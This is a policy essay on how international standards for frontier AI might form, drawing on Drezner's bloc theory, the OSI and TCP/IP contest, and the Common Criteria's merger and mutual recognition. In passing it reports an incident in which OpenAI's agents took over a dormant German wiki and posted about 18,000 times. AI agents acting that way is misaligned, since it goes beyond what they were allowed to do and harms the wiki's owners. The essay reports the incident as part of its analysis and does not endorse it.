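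Tech Policy Press' *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* gives a reason to doubt that the change was harmless. Most of the early Internet's infrastructure was in the United States and subject to US law, including the root servers for the system that turns names into addresses. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies had used the country's central position to spy on allies. But that advantage came mainly from the location of the cables, servers and companies, so the agencies could have had much the same advantage over a network that ran on OSI.

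### When powerful states agree on a standard

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that global rules depend mostly on what governments with large markets want. A company will usually follow the rules of its biggest market rather than lose it, so those governments can make rules that smaller countries have to take. When Drezner developed the theory in the 2000s, he counted only the United States and the EU as great powers in this sense. The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs Internet governance* (2007) summarises the four outcomes he expects:

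- Harmonised standards, if the US and the EU agree and the rest of the world has no strong objection.
- Club standards, if they agree but other countries resist. The two then work through smaller bodies of like-minded states, as the G7 did with its rules against money laundering.
- Rival standards, if they disagree and each has a group of allies. Genetically modified food is the usual example.
- Sham standards, if they disagree and other countries' interests also vary widely. Governments then sign principles that nobody can enforce.

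Agreement also depends on how much a state loses by changing its existing rules. Suppose two blocs would each gain 4 from a common standard, but one of them would have to rewrite its laws. If the loss from rewriting them is 3, that bloc still comes out ahead by 1. If the loss is 6, it ends up 2 worse off and will refuse unless the other bloc offers it something worth more than 2. If the loss is 10, agreeing leaves the two blocs 2 worse off between them, so no offer can help. Drezner gives the example of electrical sockets. Travellers would like a single type, but rewiring a country costs far more than buying adapters.

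Even when both sides would gain, each may want the other to change. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that most disputes over global communications have been about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no state can do better without another doing worse. The two railway companies face the same problem. Further study will not turn up a gauge that both prefer, so the result depends on their relative power.

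Krasner found that states created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, but not for remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), where power was lopsided and governments disagreed on basic principles. AI testing has something in common with both. A government can test its own companies' models without foreign help, much as the owner of a satellite can take photographs. But it can't easily find out what an unreleased foreign model can do unless the developer or the other government tells it.

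### Why TCP/IP does not fit the theory

Drezner attributed TCP/IP's victory to agreement between the United States and Europe. A writer for the Internet Governance Project thinks Drezner's theory works in 75–80% of cases, but objects that in this one Europeans opposed TCP/IP and Washington was divided. On those facts, the theory predicts rival standards, but the rivalry did not last.

The theory does no better if we judge by official policy. The American and European governments had agreed on OSI by 1988, so under the theory OSI should have become the harmonised world standard. TCP/IP won instead, and no agreement between governments produced that result. The Internet Governance Project credits researchers, private companies and better technology, and writes that deliberate state power had almost nothing to do with TCP/IP's success. This understates the role of the US Defense Department,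 which had paid for much of the TCP/IP software and forced its contractors to use it.

Drezner's theory works best for rules that governments can enforce against companies. Thousands of network administrators chose which protocols to use, and few officials checked what they installed. Once users had chosen, network effects also restrained governments. In the 2000s European governments objected to American control over ICANN, the organisation that coordinates Internet names and addresses, but the EU never set up a competing system because splitting the Internet would have done everyone too much harm.

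Governments have more control over frontier AI than they had over computer networks because only a few companies build it. They also lose less by setting their own standards, since a European test still works in Europe even if Americans ignore it. Drezner's theory may therefore fit AI better than it fitted networks.

### Where the main governments stand

Drezner counts China as a great power too, because its market is now large enough. Under his theory, a worldwide standard therefore needs agreement among at least three governments.

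The United States wants to lead on standards without slowing its own developers. President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would help China catch up (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). But his administration has become more willing to talk to China. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks".

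Four days later Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI". They did agree to put a new Board of Trade into operation. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips, and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the alert system. Trump was due to host China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House that Thursday.

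Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that more talks were due that month. Public statements still had not explained which incidents would require an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after a warning.

An alert system requires less agreement than a common test because each government could keep testing models in its own way. The governments would still need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, or one might not report something the other considered serious. Each would also be disclosing its own failures to its main rival, which gives both a reason to prefer a narrow rule, perhaps one that covers only incidents whose effects are already spreading across a border.

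The EU already has binding rules, and American companies are following them. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Washington to lead a global AI standards push* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU in September, after its agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and posted there about 18,000 times. The EU has also appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to support its AI rules, at least 80% of them from the EU and its close neighbours. The EU can make foreign developers report to it as long as they want European customers, so it needs a treaty less than the others do.

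China prefers bodies that are open to every state. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and presented it partly as a way to give developing countries a say. China's action plan from the same month supports standards work in ISO, the IEC and the ITU. China has a vote in bodies like these but is not a member of the network of national AI institutes. European governments had a similar reason to prefer ISO and CCITT in the 1970s, because they had votes there but none among ARPA's contractors.

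Britain coordinates the institutes' network and is now looking for a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, the EU and China, so an agreement there would be influential. But members with such different aims may find it easiest to agree on wording that contains no commitments.

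In Drezner's terms, different parts of AI policy seem headed for different outcomes:

| Matter | Positions in late 2026 | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot may tell the public | China sets detailed rules on political content that Western governments would reject | Rival standards |
| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | The US, the EU and several allies share methods; China is outside their network | Club standards |
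| Alerts about serious incidents | The US has proposed a channel; China has not publicly committed itself | A narrow agreement, or none |
| General principles of human control | Britain is seeking G20 support | Sham standards, unless the text sets specific duties |

Incident reporting seems to give the Manchester Compact its best chance of avoiding the last outcome, because governments could agree on a common form for reports without agreeing on how safe a model has to be.

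### OpenAI's proposal of 21 September

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* appeared the day after Bessent's meeting with He. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the development of their successors. OpenAI says this is not yet happening without humans, and that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version until it can be done safely.

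OpenAI wants the United States to lead the setting of global AI standards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the company's plan would build on the AI institutes of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Britain. The institutes would work through the US centre at NIST and through national industry bodies, and consult independent experts and developers of both open and closed models. The standards would apply to frontier models, which the institutes would identify by their scores on capability benchmarks.

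OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards self-improvement, including how much of a company's research AI systems do on their own. The standards could also specify which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review. A common severity scale would help governments classify and track incidents. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) cites an OpenAI official who wants this scale to cover incidents both during testing and after release.

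OpenAI writes that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Under its plan, the institutes would publish a measurement method, and each government would decide whether to write it into law. OpenAI compares this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their authority. The plan doesn't rule out binding domestic rules. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

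In Drezner's scheme this is a club, and China is not a member. Its absence matters most for measuring automated research. If the institutes found that American developers' systems were close to a dangerous level of autonomy, Washington would have to decide, without comparable figures from China, whether to hold the developers back. The figures would also be sensitive. Anthropic has already redacted evidence of this kind from METR's findings, and governments would have stronger reasons to keep it from each other.

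The choice of the US centre as leader is also doubtful. The Next Web points out that it has no permanent director. Chris Fall left after three months, and his predecessor lasted four days. The EU, whose own AI Office is already collecting incident reports, could reasonably ask why it should follow a centre that is still choosing a director. But the US centre does influence test methods, since the institutes' network based its first guidance on an American draft. If OpenAI's plan went ahead, the United States would probably write the first version again, and Krasner's theory suggests that other states would then have to bargain from its terms.

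### Trade rules that favour international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a regulation follows the standard, the agreement presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU under the requirement to use international standards. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, although the international food standard also covered other species.

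Trade pressure has also affected digital standards. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard incompatible with the one in ordinary Wi-Fi equipment. The US government objected, partly on trade grounds, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. ISO rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is weaker for frontier AI. It covers goods, and most customers use frontier models as an online service. It also accepts national security as a legitimate aim, so a government could defend its own test for cyber capabilities. A ruling would also be hard to enforce. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since before 2020, leaving it with no judges, so a country that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing.

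The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade affects which organisation should publish a standard, because it defines a body as international only if membership is open to at least all WTO members. A document from SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, would have a good claim to be an international standard, while one from the ten-member network of institutes probably would not. If the institutes want their methods to have legal weight in trade disputes, they have reason to submit them to ISO after trying them out.

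OSI got little help from a similar trade code that took effect in 1980. The code applied to governments and standards bodies, so administrators could install TCP/IP without breaking it. AI developers have to satisfy regulators as well as users, so a formal standard with legal advantages could matter more to them.

### Whether one standard could win without Washington and Beijing

A common test method could spread worldwide without a formal agreement between the United States and China. Anyone can download Inspect, the British institute's test software, and a laboratory in Beijing could run the same benchmark as one in London without approval from its foreign ministry. European researchers adopted TCP/IP in much the same way. The American and Chinese governments would have little reason to object, because neither would have to share its results.

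This would work only for tests that evaluators can publish. For secret tests, such as those on biological weapons, a Chinese evaluator would have to get American or British cooperation or write its own.

A worldwide reporting rule would need the consent of both the United States and China, which are home to most frontier developers. If either refused, it could forbid its developers to report, and the rule would leave out many of the models it was meant to cover. The EU can threaten to shut a company out of its market, but that has no force against a developer that does not sell there, and not enough against one whose government has made disclosure illegal.

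TCP/IP never needed this kind of consent from governments because it required so little of them. A country could join the Internet without telling the United States what its computers were for. But a report on a frontier model may describe how well the model can break into networks, how far it can automate AI research, and where its safeguards fail, all of which a rival's military would want to know.

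### What lasting blocs would mean

If rival blocs persist, a developer that sells in both will have to run two sets of tests. A large company could bear the extra cost. But it might also build a separate version of its model for each market, and regulators in one bloc could then learn little about their version from test results in the other.

Secrecy between the blocs would slow the discovery of new dangers. Suppose one kind of accident happens on average once a month in each bloc, and investigators recognise the pattern after three reports. They would need three months on average if each bloc kept its reports to itself, but only a month and a half if the blocs shared them. A notification channel could shorten the delay somewhat, but only for incidents serious enough to trigger an alert.

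Each bloc would also know less about the other's models and might assume the worst. If American officials could not tell whether a Chinese model had crossed a dangerous threshold, they would find it harder to justify slowing their own developers, as would Chinese officials in the reverse case. The incompatibility between OSI and TCP/IP inconvenienced users but gave neither side a reason to take more risks.

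Countries outside the blocs would have to choose between them or accept certificates from both. If these countries mainly wanted cheap models quickly, each bloc might be tempted to make its test easier to pass. One advantage of separate tests is that the blocs could check them against each other by running both on Chinese models that anyone can download.

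## Bridges, mergers and mutual recognition

Separate standards can later be connected or merged. Engineers connected OSI to TCP/IP while the two were still competing, and parts of OSI are in daily use on the Internet. In the same years, governments in North America and Europe had rival rules for testing whether a computer was secure, but they merged the rules and agreed to accept each other's certificates. This merger is a closer parallel for AI than the protocol contest because it concerned evaluation.

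### How OSI's applications ran over TCP

In the mid-1980s, programmers who wanted to try OSI's e-mail or directory service had few networks to run them on, because OSI's lower layers were unfinished. Marshall Rose and Dwight Cass, who worked for the aerospace company Northrop, worked around this by running the services over TCP. *ISO Transport Service on top of the TCP* (Rose and Cass, 1987) describes the method, which engineers call RFC 1006 after the paper's number in the Internet's document series.

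The method relies on OSI's layering, in which an application needs a certain service from the layer below, such as reliable delivery, but can run over any protocol that provides it. When an OSI application requested a connection, the RFC 1006 software opened a TCP connection to the other computer and used it to carry the messages of class 0, OSI's simplest transport protocol. The software also marked where each block of data began and ended, because OSI applications use separate blocks and TCP delivers a continuous stream of bytes. Since TCP already replaced lost data, class 0 over TCP did the same job as the much more elaborate class 4.

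Rose and Cass meant this as a step towards OSI. Users could gain experience with OSI applications straight away, and networks could switch to OSI's lower layers once those were ready.

Rose also wrote most of the early version of the ISO Development Environment (ISODE), a free package of OSI software. According to *ISODE high-level explanation* (Rose, 1991), the package had about 250,000 lines of code and a manual of more than 1,000 pages. Anyone could use, change or sell it. One component, the transport switch, used the destination computer's address to select a suitable set of lower layers: class 4 over datagrams, class 0 over X.25, or RFC 1006 over TCP. When a real OSI network became available, an application could move to it without code changes.

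Two sites with different lower layers still could not connect directly. Suppose a university ran OSI's directory service over TCP and a ministry in another country ran it over X.25. ISODE could link them through a bridge, a computer that supported both TCP and X.25. The bridge accepted the university's connection, opened a second one to the ministry and copied the data across. OSI's model did not permit such a device, and Rose conceded that it left problems with accounting and access control. But the bridge could also join the incompatible transport classes that OSI's own committees had approved. ISODE also had gateways that translated between the OSI and Internet protocols for e-mail and file transfer.

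By 1992 ISODE was the most widely deployed OSI implementation, according to *An Introduction to the ISODE Consortium* (Hardcastle-Kille, 1992). A trial directory that ran mostly on ISODE held more than half a million entries on over 400 servers in 20 countries. ISODE's developers had done a lot of interoperability testing and almost no conformance testing. ISODE had therefore developed much as Internet software did, as free code that people tested against other implementations.

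The bridge probably helped TCP/IP more than OSI. A university that wanted OSI's directory could now use it without buying OSI's lower layers. In the mailing-list discussion about GOSIP that includes Purvy, Dave Crocker suggests that ISODE also let people keep using TCP/IP while OSI matured. OSI's suppliers had so little to sell that it is hard to say how many sales they lost this way.

### The parts of OSI that survived

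OSI's directory standard, X.500, describes a worldwide database of people and organisations. Each entry has attributes, such as a surname and a telephone number, and a place in a tree that runs from countries down to individuals. Searching it required a computer to run a full set of OSI protocols, which was too much for many personal computers of the time.

Two groups of programmers separately built simpler ways to access X.500 directories. Nexor's *Prehistory of LDAP* recounts that both submitted their designs to the IETF, which had them merged into the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP). Many organisations still use LDAP to look up staff and check their logins. *The Lightweight Directory Access Protocol* (Howes, 1995) explains that LDAP kept X.500's entries, names and tree structure but ran directly over TCP and left out rarely used features. A simple search request shrank from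 237 bytes to 105. Searches were slower at first (41 milliseconds against 32 for a single entry) because Howes's server, itself built on ISODE, had to translate each request into X.500's protocol.

X.509 came from the same group of standards. It defines a certificate, a digital document in which an authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. A browser uses one to check that it has reached a bank's website and not an impostor's. Doug Steedman led the CCITT group that wrote X.509. In *X.509 (1985-1988)*, Steedman (2022) recalls that members saw it as a general technique that could work outside the directory. He also says they worked like a design team and did not cram in incompatible ideas just so every contributor could claim victory. He is praising his own group, but X.509 did differ from the transport classes in this respect.

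X.509 needed some adaptation before the Internet could use it. Housley (2022) reports in *Use of X.509 in Internet Standards* that a 1993 secure e-mail scheme based on the first version never came into use, and that he knows of no implementation of the second. The third version, in 1997, let users add their own fields. The IETF published a profile of it in 1999, which was very widely adopted. The worldwide directory X.509 was written for never came about, but a website can send its certificate directly to the browser.

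IS-IS, a routing protocol, is a less obvious survivor, because the Internet had a good alternative. Routers inside one company's network use IS-IS to exchange information about which links are working, so that each can calculate the shortest paths. ISO designed it for OSI's datagrams, and *Use of OSI IS-IS for routing in TCP/IP and dual environments* (Callon, 1990) extended it to the Internet's. The IETF had its own protocol, OSPF, which calculates paths in the same way. According to Philip Smith's *Comparing IS-IS and OSPF*, Cisco's IS-IS software was much more stable than its OSPF software in the early 1990s, so the biggest Internet providers chose IS-IS. They then pressed Cisco for improvements, and any competitor that wanted their business had to match those improvements. Cisco later rewrote its OSPF software and closed the gap, but by then the installed base favoured OSI's protocol,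 and most of the biggest providers stayed with it.

OSI's vocabulary has lasted too. Smith's slides, last updated in 2025, place IS-IS directly on "Layer 2", although TCP/IP never had seven layers.

All of these could work without the rest of OSI. IS-IS runs inside a single network, so an Internet provider could adopt it without asking its neighbours. X.509 and X.500's data model met needs that the Internet had no settled way to meet, and engineers could remove the parts they did not want. OSI's e-mail system, by contrast, competed with Internet mail that already worked, and its users needed other people to switch too. An AI framework that fails as a whole might still leave behind a useful format for incident reports or a common severity scale, if its designers make that part easy to use separately.

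### Three sets of rules for secure computers

In the early 1980s the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. A product could earn one of six grades, from C1 up to A1, and products that fell short of C1 got a D. Each grade combined functional requirements for what the product did, such as labelling files by secrecy, with assurance requirements for the evidence that it did this properly. That evidence ranged from basic testing at the bottom to mathematical proofs at the top.

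The grades tied assurance to functions, so a developer who wanted more assurance also had to add the higher grade's functions, even if its customers had no use for them. The NSA's National Computer Security Center did all the early evaluations itself and completed about three a year. Richard Smith writes in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* that the agency hoped companies like IBM and DEC would upgrade their ordinary operating systems to the highest grades. They never did, and nearly all the products that reached those grades were specialized products for the military and intelligence agencies.

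Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands developed a more flexible scheme, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the European Commission published in 1991. The developer wrote a "security target" that listed what its product was supposed to protect against. The grades, E0 to E6, measured only how much confidence there was that the product did so. Commercial laboratories evaluated the products. Canada published its own criteria in early 1993, and the United States produced a draft replacement for the Orange Book at about the same time.

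Smith counted 242 evaluations from 1984 to 1999 on the American, British and Australian lists. From 1994 there were about 30 a year, most of them under ITSEC. Some of this work was duplicated. Version 3 of Microsoft's Windows NT, for example, received a C2 rating under the Orange Book in 1995 and an E3 rating under ITSEC in 1996. A mid-range ITSEC evaluation cost around $1 million, and one developer informally estimated that a roughly comparable American one cost $2.5 million.

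### How governments merged the rules

ISO had begun work on an international set of criteria in 1990, in a subcommittee of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, but the merger started outside ISO. According to NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998), seven government organisations pooled their efforts in June 1993. Two were American (NIST and the NSA), and the others came from Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Together they were responsible for all the European and North American criteria.

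The seven set up an editorial board to write a single text, the Common Criteria. The board passed early versions to ISO's working group, which adopted them as its own drafts from 1994 and sent back comments. The seven finished version 1.0 in January 1996, tried it on real products, asked for public comments, and then revised it extensively. Version 2.0 followed in April 1998 and became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

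The Common Criteria kept ITSEC's security targets and added "protection profiles", reusable lists of requirements for a type of product. A group of banks could write one for firewalls, for instance, and any manufacturer could build to it. Profile writers chose requirements from a large catalogue, much as buyers of OSI chose from its options. These choices caused fewer problems than in OSI, because two certified firewalls don't have to exchange data. The differences between profiles mainly made certificates harder to compare.

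The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Smith matched them to the older grades, with a warning that experts disagreed about the correspondence:

| Common Criteria | Official description | ITSEC | Orange Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Functionally tested | None | None |
| EAL 2 | Structurally tested | E1 | C1 |
| EAL 3 | Methodically tested and checked | E2 | C2 |
| EAL 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | E3 | B1 |
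| EAL 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | E4 | B2 |
| EAL 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | E5 | B3 |
| EAL 7 | Formally verified design and tested | E6 | A1 |

Windows NT's two grades, C2 under the Orange Book and E3 under ITSEC, are in different rows of this table. The Orange Book would have required secrecy labels for a B1 grade, whereas ITSEC let Microsoft describe the functions its product had.

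In October 1998 Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement, under which each country accepts certificates issued by the others. A developer who would have paid $1 million for an evaluation in each of the five countries could now pay once. Australia and New Zealand joined next, and six more countries, including the Netherlands, joined in May 2000, bringing the total to 13, according to NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000). Membership later doubled to 26. Some members accept certificates but do not issue them. Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

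### How far recognition went

Governments limited which certificates they would accept. For years the agreement covered certificates only up to EAL 4, according to Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*. The text signed in 2000, Common Criteria Portal's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates*, also let countries decline a certificate in some cases, such as when a product was to protect classified information. A 2014 revision lowered the general limit to EAL 2, except for products that follow a protection profile written jointly by several countries.

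A smaller group of European countries went further. In *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, Germany's information security agency (BSI) lists British, French and Dutch certificates that Germany recognised up to EAL 7. Trust was evidently easier among a few agencies that knew each other's work. The worldwide agreement saved developers the least on the most demanding evaluations, which were the most expensive to repeat.

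### Whether the certificates measured security

Critics of the Common Criteria complained that it measured paperwork more than security. A higher assurance level meant that the developer had documented more and the laboratory had checked more. Common Criteria India, the Indian government's site for its scheme, acknowledges that a higher level does not mean a product is harder to break into. The developer's security target could also include assumptions about how customers would use the product. If it assumed that only trusted people could reach the machine, a laboratory could confirm that the product met the target, but a customer who connected the machine to the open Internet would learn little from the certificate.

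Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and one of the scheme's main critics, made a milder complaint in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). He thought evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection, but not worth its cost. Smith defended evaluation in Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007). He said evaluations led to more secure products, though they had never been able to guarantee that products had no flaws, and that companies were right to ask whether they got enough for their money.

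Neither could point to good data. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that nobody had measured how effective the American scheme was. Developers, laboratories and agencies all told the GAO that independent testing had benefits, but they had invested in it and would be expected to say so. The scheme was also slow. According to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), agencies often found that the list of certified products lacked what they needed or had only older versions.

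Mutual recognition also created a risk that developers shopping for a low price might find a lenient laboratory. Smith observed that developers went to whichever laboratories cost least. In late 1999, American laboratories' first estimates for a Common Criteria evaluation were two to three times as high as British ones, and a British certificate counted in both countries. Smith expected prices to converge because every laboratory had to follow the same method. The main protection against leniency was that a government authority in each country reviewed every evaluation before issuing a certificate.

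### Attempts to join AI standards

AI standards bodies are already drawing on each other's work. MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, reports that parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 42119 now cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. Because they are only examples, a tester can follow part 2 without running any of them. MLCommons is also contributing to part 8, on what makes a benchmark useful, and to a guide for companies that use ISO/IEC 42001.

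NIST has tried to give formal standards bodies a head start by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that those bodies can then take up. It bases them on comments from people who would not normally attend an ISO meeting. Roberts and Ziosi think that bodies like ISO could make much more use of this process. The Common Criteria's editorial board worked in a similar way, but its members also ran the national testing schemes. They had committed to replacing their own criteria with the result, whereas nobody has promised to retire an existing AI test when ISO publishes one.

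The Appia Foundation is the most ambitious bridging attempt so far. It plans to turn general standards, such as ISO's, into free specifications that an assessor can check. The specifications will have two layers, one containing requirements and guidance and the other helping assessors test whether a company meets them. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Appia on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard. Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, helped bring the OSI-TCP/IP contest into the debate over AI rules.

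Appia also wants companies to reuse evidence. Suppose a company uses another developer's model to build a program that summarises patients' notes, then sells it to a hospital. If the developer has already shown that the model meets certain requirements, the company can pass on that evidence and test only what it added. This could save a lot of work, and Armilla AI, an insurer and Appia member, hopes it will help underwriters price risks.

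Mutual recognition works best for facts that stay true when someone combines the parts, such as where the training data came from. A model's behaviour may change. A developer might show that its model rarely gives dangerous instructions in a chat window, but a company could then connect the model to a hospital's records and let it act by itself. The old result would then be like a Common Criteria certificate for a product used in a setting its security target had ruled out.

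OpenAI, which helped found Appia, also looks forward to a network of national institutions that share methods and recognise each other's trusted evidence (*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). It lists SC 42 among the bodies it takes part in, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had described the company as largely absent from formal standards work, so its participation may be recent or slight.

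### Leaving the frontier to faster bodies

Roberts and Ziosi consider three ways to deal with the slowness of formal standards bodies, and object to two of them. New organisations could replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for the Internet. Roberts and Ziosi reject this because safety standards need outside pressure, which formal bodies can help to supply through their ties to governments and certifiers. ISO could also speed up, since it has fast-track procedures and can accept texts written elsewhere. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that it would be fast enough, and they fear weaker scrutiny would give companies more control.

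They would prefer formal bodies to write high-level standards on "trailing-edge" matters, where people already know roughly what good practice is, and industry groups and government institutes to write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. They point out that a standard for shipping containers can give the exact dimensions and be complete. A standard for testing AI can recommend that developers check for dangerous capabilities, but somebody else has to keep the actual tests up to date. They found that the government institutes' ties to SC 42 looked weak.

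RFC 1006 divided the work along similar lines. Committees had written the applications, and a faster group supplied a working layer for them to run on. This let people use OSI's applications years earlier than they otherwise could have. They also learned which parts of OSI they could do without, and LDAP's designers soon removed several of those parts.

The division could go wrong if formal bodies handled only management and procedure. Certificates would then show that a company had a process for testing its models, but the standard would not cover the tests themselves. This is close to the complaint about paperwork, and a buyer might mistake such a certificate for evidence that a model is safe. A formal standard could reduce the problem by requiring certificates to list the exact tests the developer ran and who wrote them. Someone would also have to decide when a test is settled enough to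 move to the formal body, and a developer that did badly on the test would have a reason to say it was not.

### What made the merger possible, and what AI has

The six countries that wrote the Common Criteria were all NATO members, used to sharing secrets and often defending the same networks. The closest equivalent in AI is the network of national institutes, which covers all six, either directly or through the EU. China is outside both the network and the Common Criteria agreement. The Common Criteria became useful without China, but China's absence matters more for AI, because a dangerous model can harm people in countries that never agreed to its test, while a weak firewall mostly harms its owner.

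The founders also had customers who wanted certificates. Before the merger, developers needed a British ITSEC evaluation to sell security products to the British government. Smith notes that Britain enforced its rule, while the United States did not enforce its own. No government yet requires comparable certificates for frontier models, so developers would save little if other countries recognised them.

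Licensed laboratories for AI testing are further off. The Common Criteria relied on independent laboratories that met certain requirements, and a government authority checked their results. AI institutes still do much of their testing themselves, as the NSA's centre did in the 1980s, and METR works under agreements with the developers it reviews. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors of AI management systems, not testing laboratories. Governments could license laboratories for tests that different evaluators can reliably repeat. Licensing would make less sense for tests that are harder to repeat, because an authority could not tell a careless laboratory from a competent one that had used a different method.

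Governments could begin without certificates by agreeing on what each result must include. In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used, and how they checked the results. The institutes ask for much of the same in their own guidance. If an evaluator in Singapore recorded all this, one in London could judge whether to accept the result or repeat only part of the test.

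Products changed too often for Common Criteria evaluations to keep up. Of the evaluations Smith counted from 1987 onward, 38% were repeats, many of them for new versions of old products. If a laboratory starts evaluating a product on the day it comes out and takes a year, the certificate is useful for two years when the developer replaces the product after three. If the developer replaces it after four months, the certificate arrives eight months too late. Frontier AI developers replace their models on a schedule closer to four months than to three years.

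Two things make this less difficult than it sounds. Much AI testing is automatic, so evaluators can repeat a benchmark on a new model within days. A model's parameters also do not change until the developer changes them, so a certificate could name an exact version with its safeguards and tools. The developer would then have to tell the evaluator about every update, however small, and somebody would have to decide which updates needed a new test.

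Slow tests would still be a problem. Studies of whether a model helps people make weapons need human volunteers and experts, and the results are often secret. If governments followed the example of EAL 4, they would accept each other's routine tests but insist on running the weapons studies themselves. Developers would save some money, but they would still have to repeat the tests that take longest.
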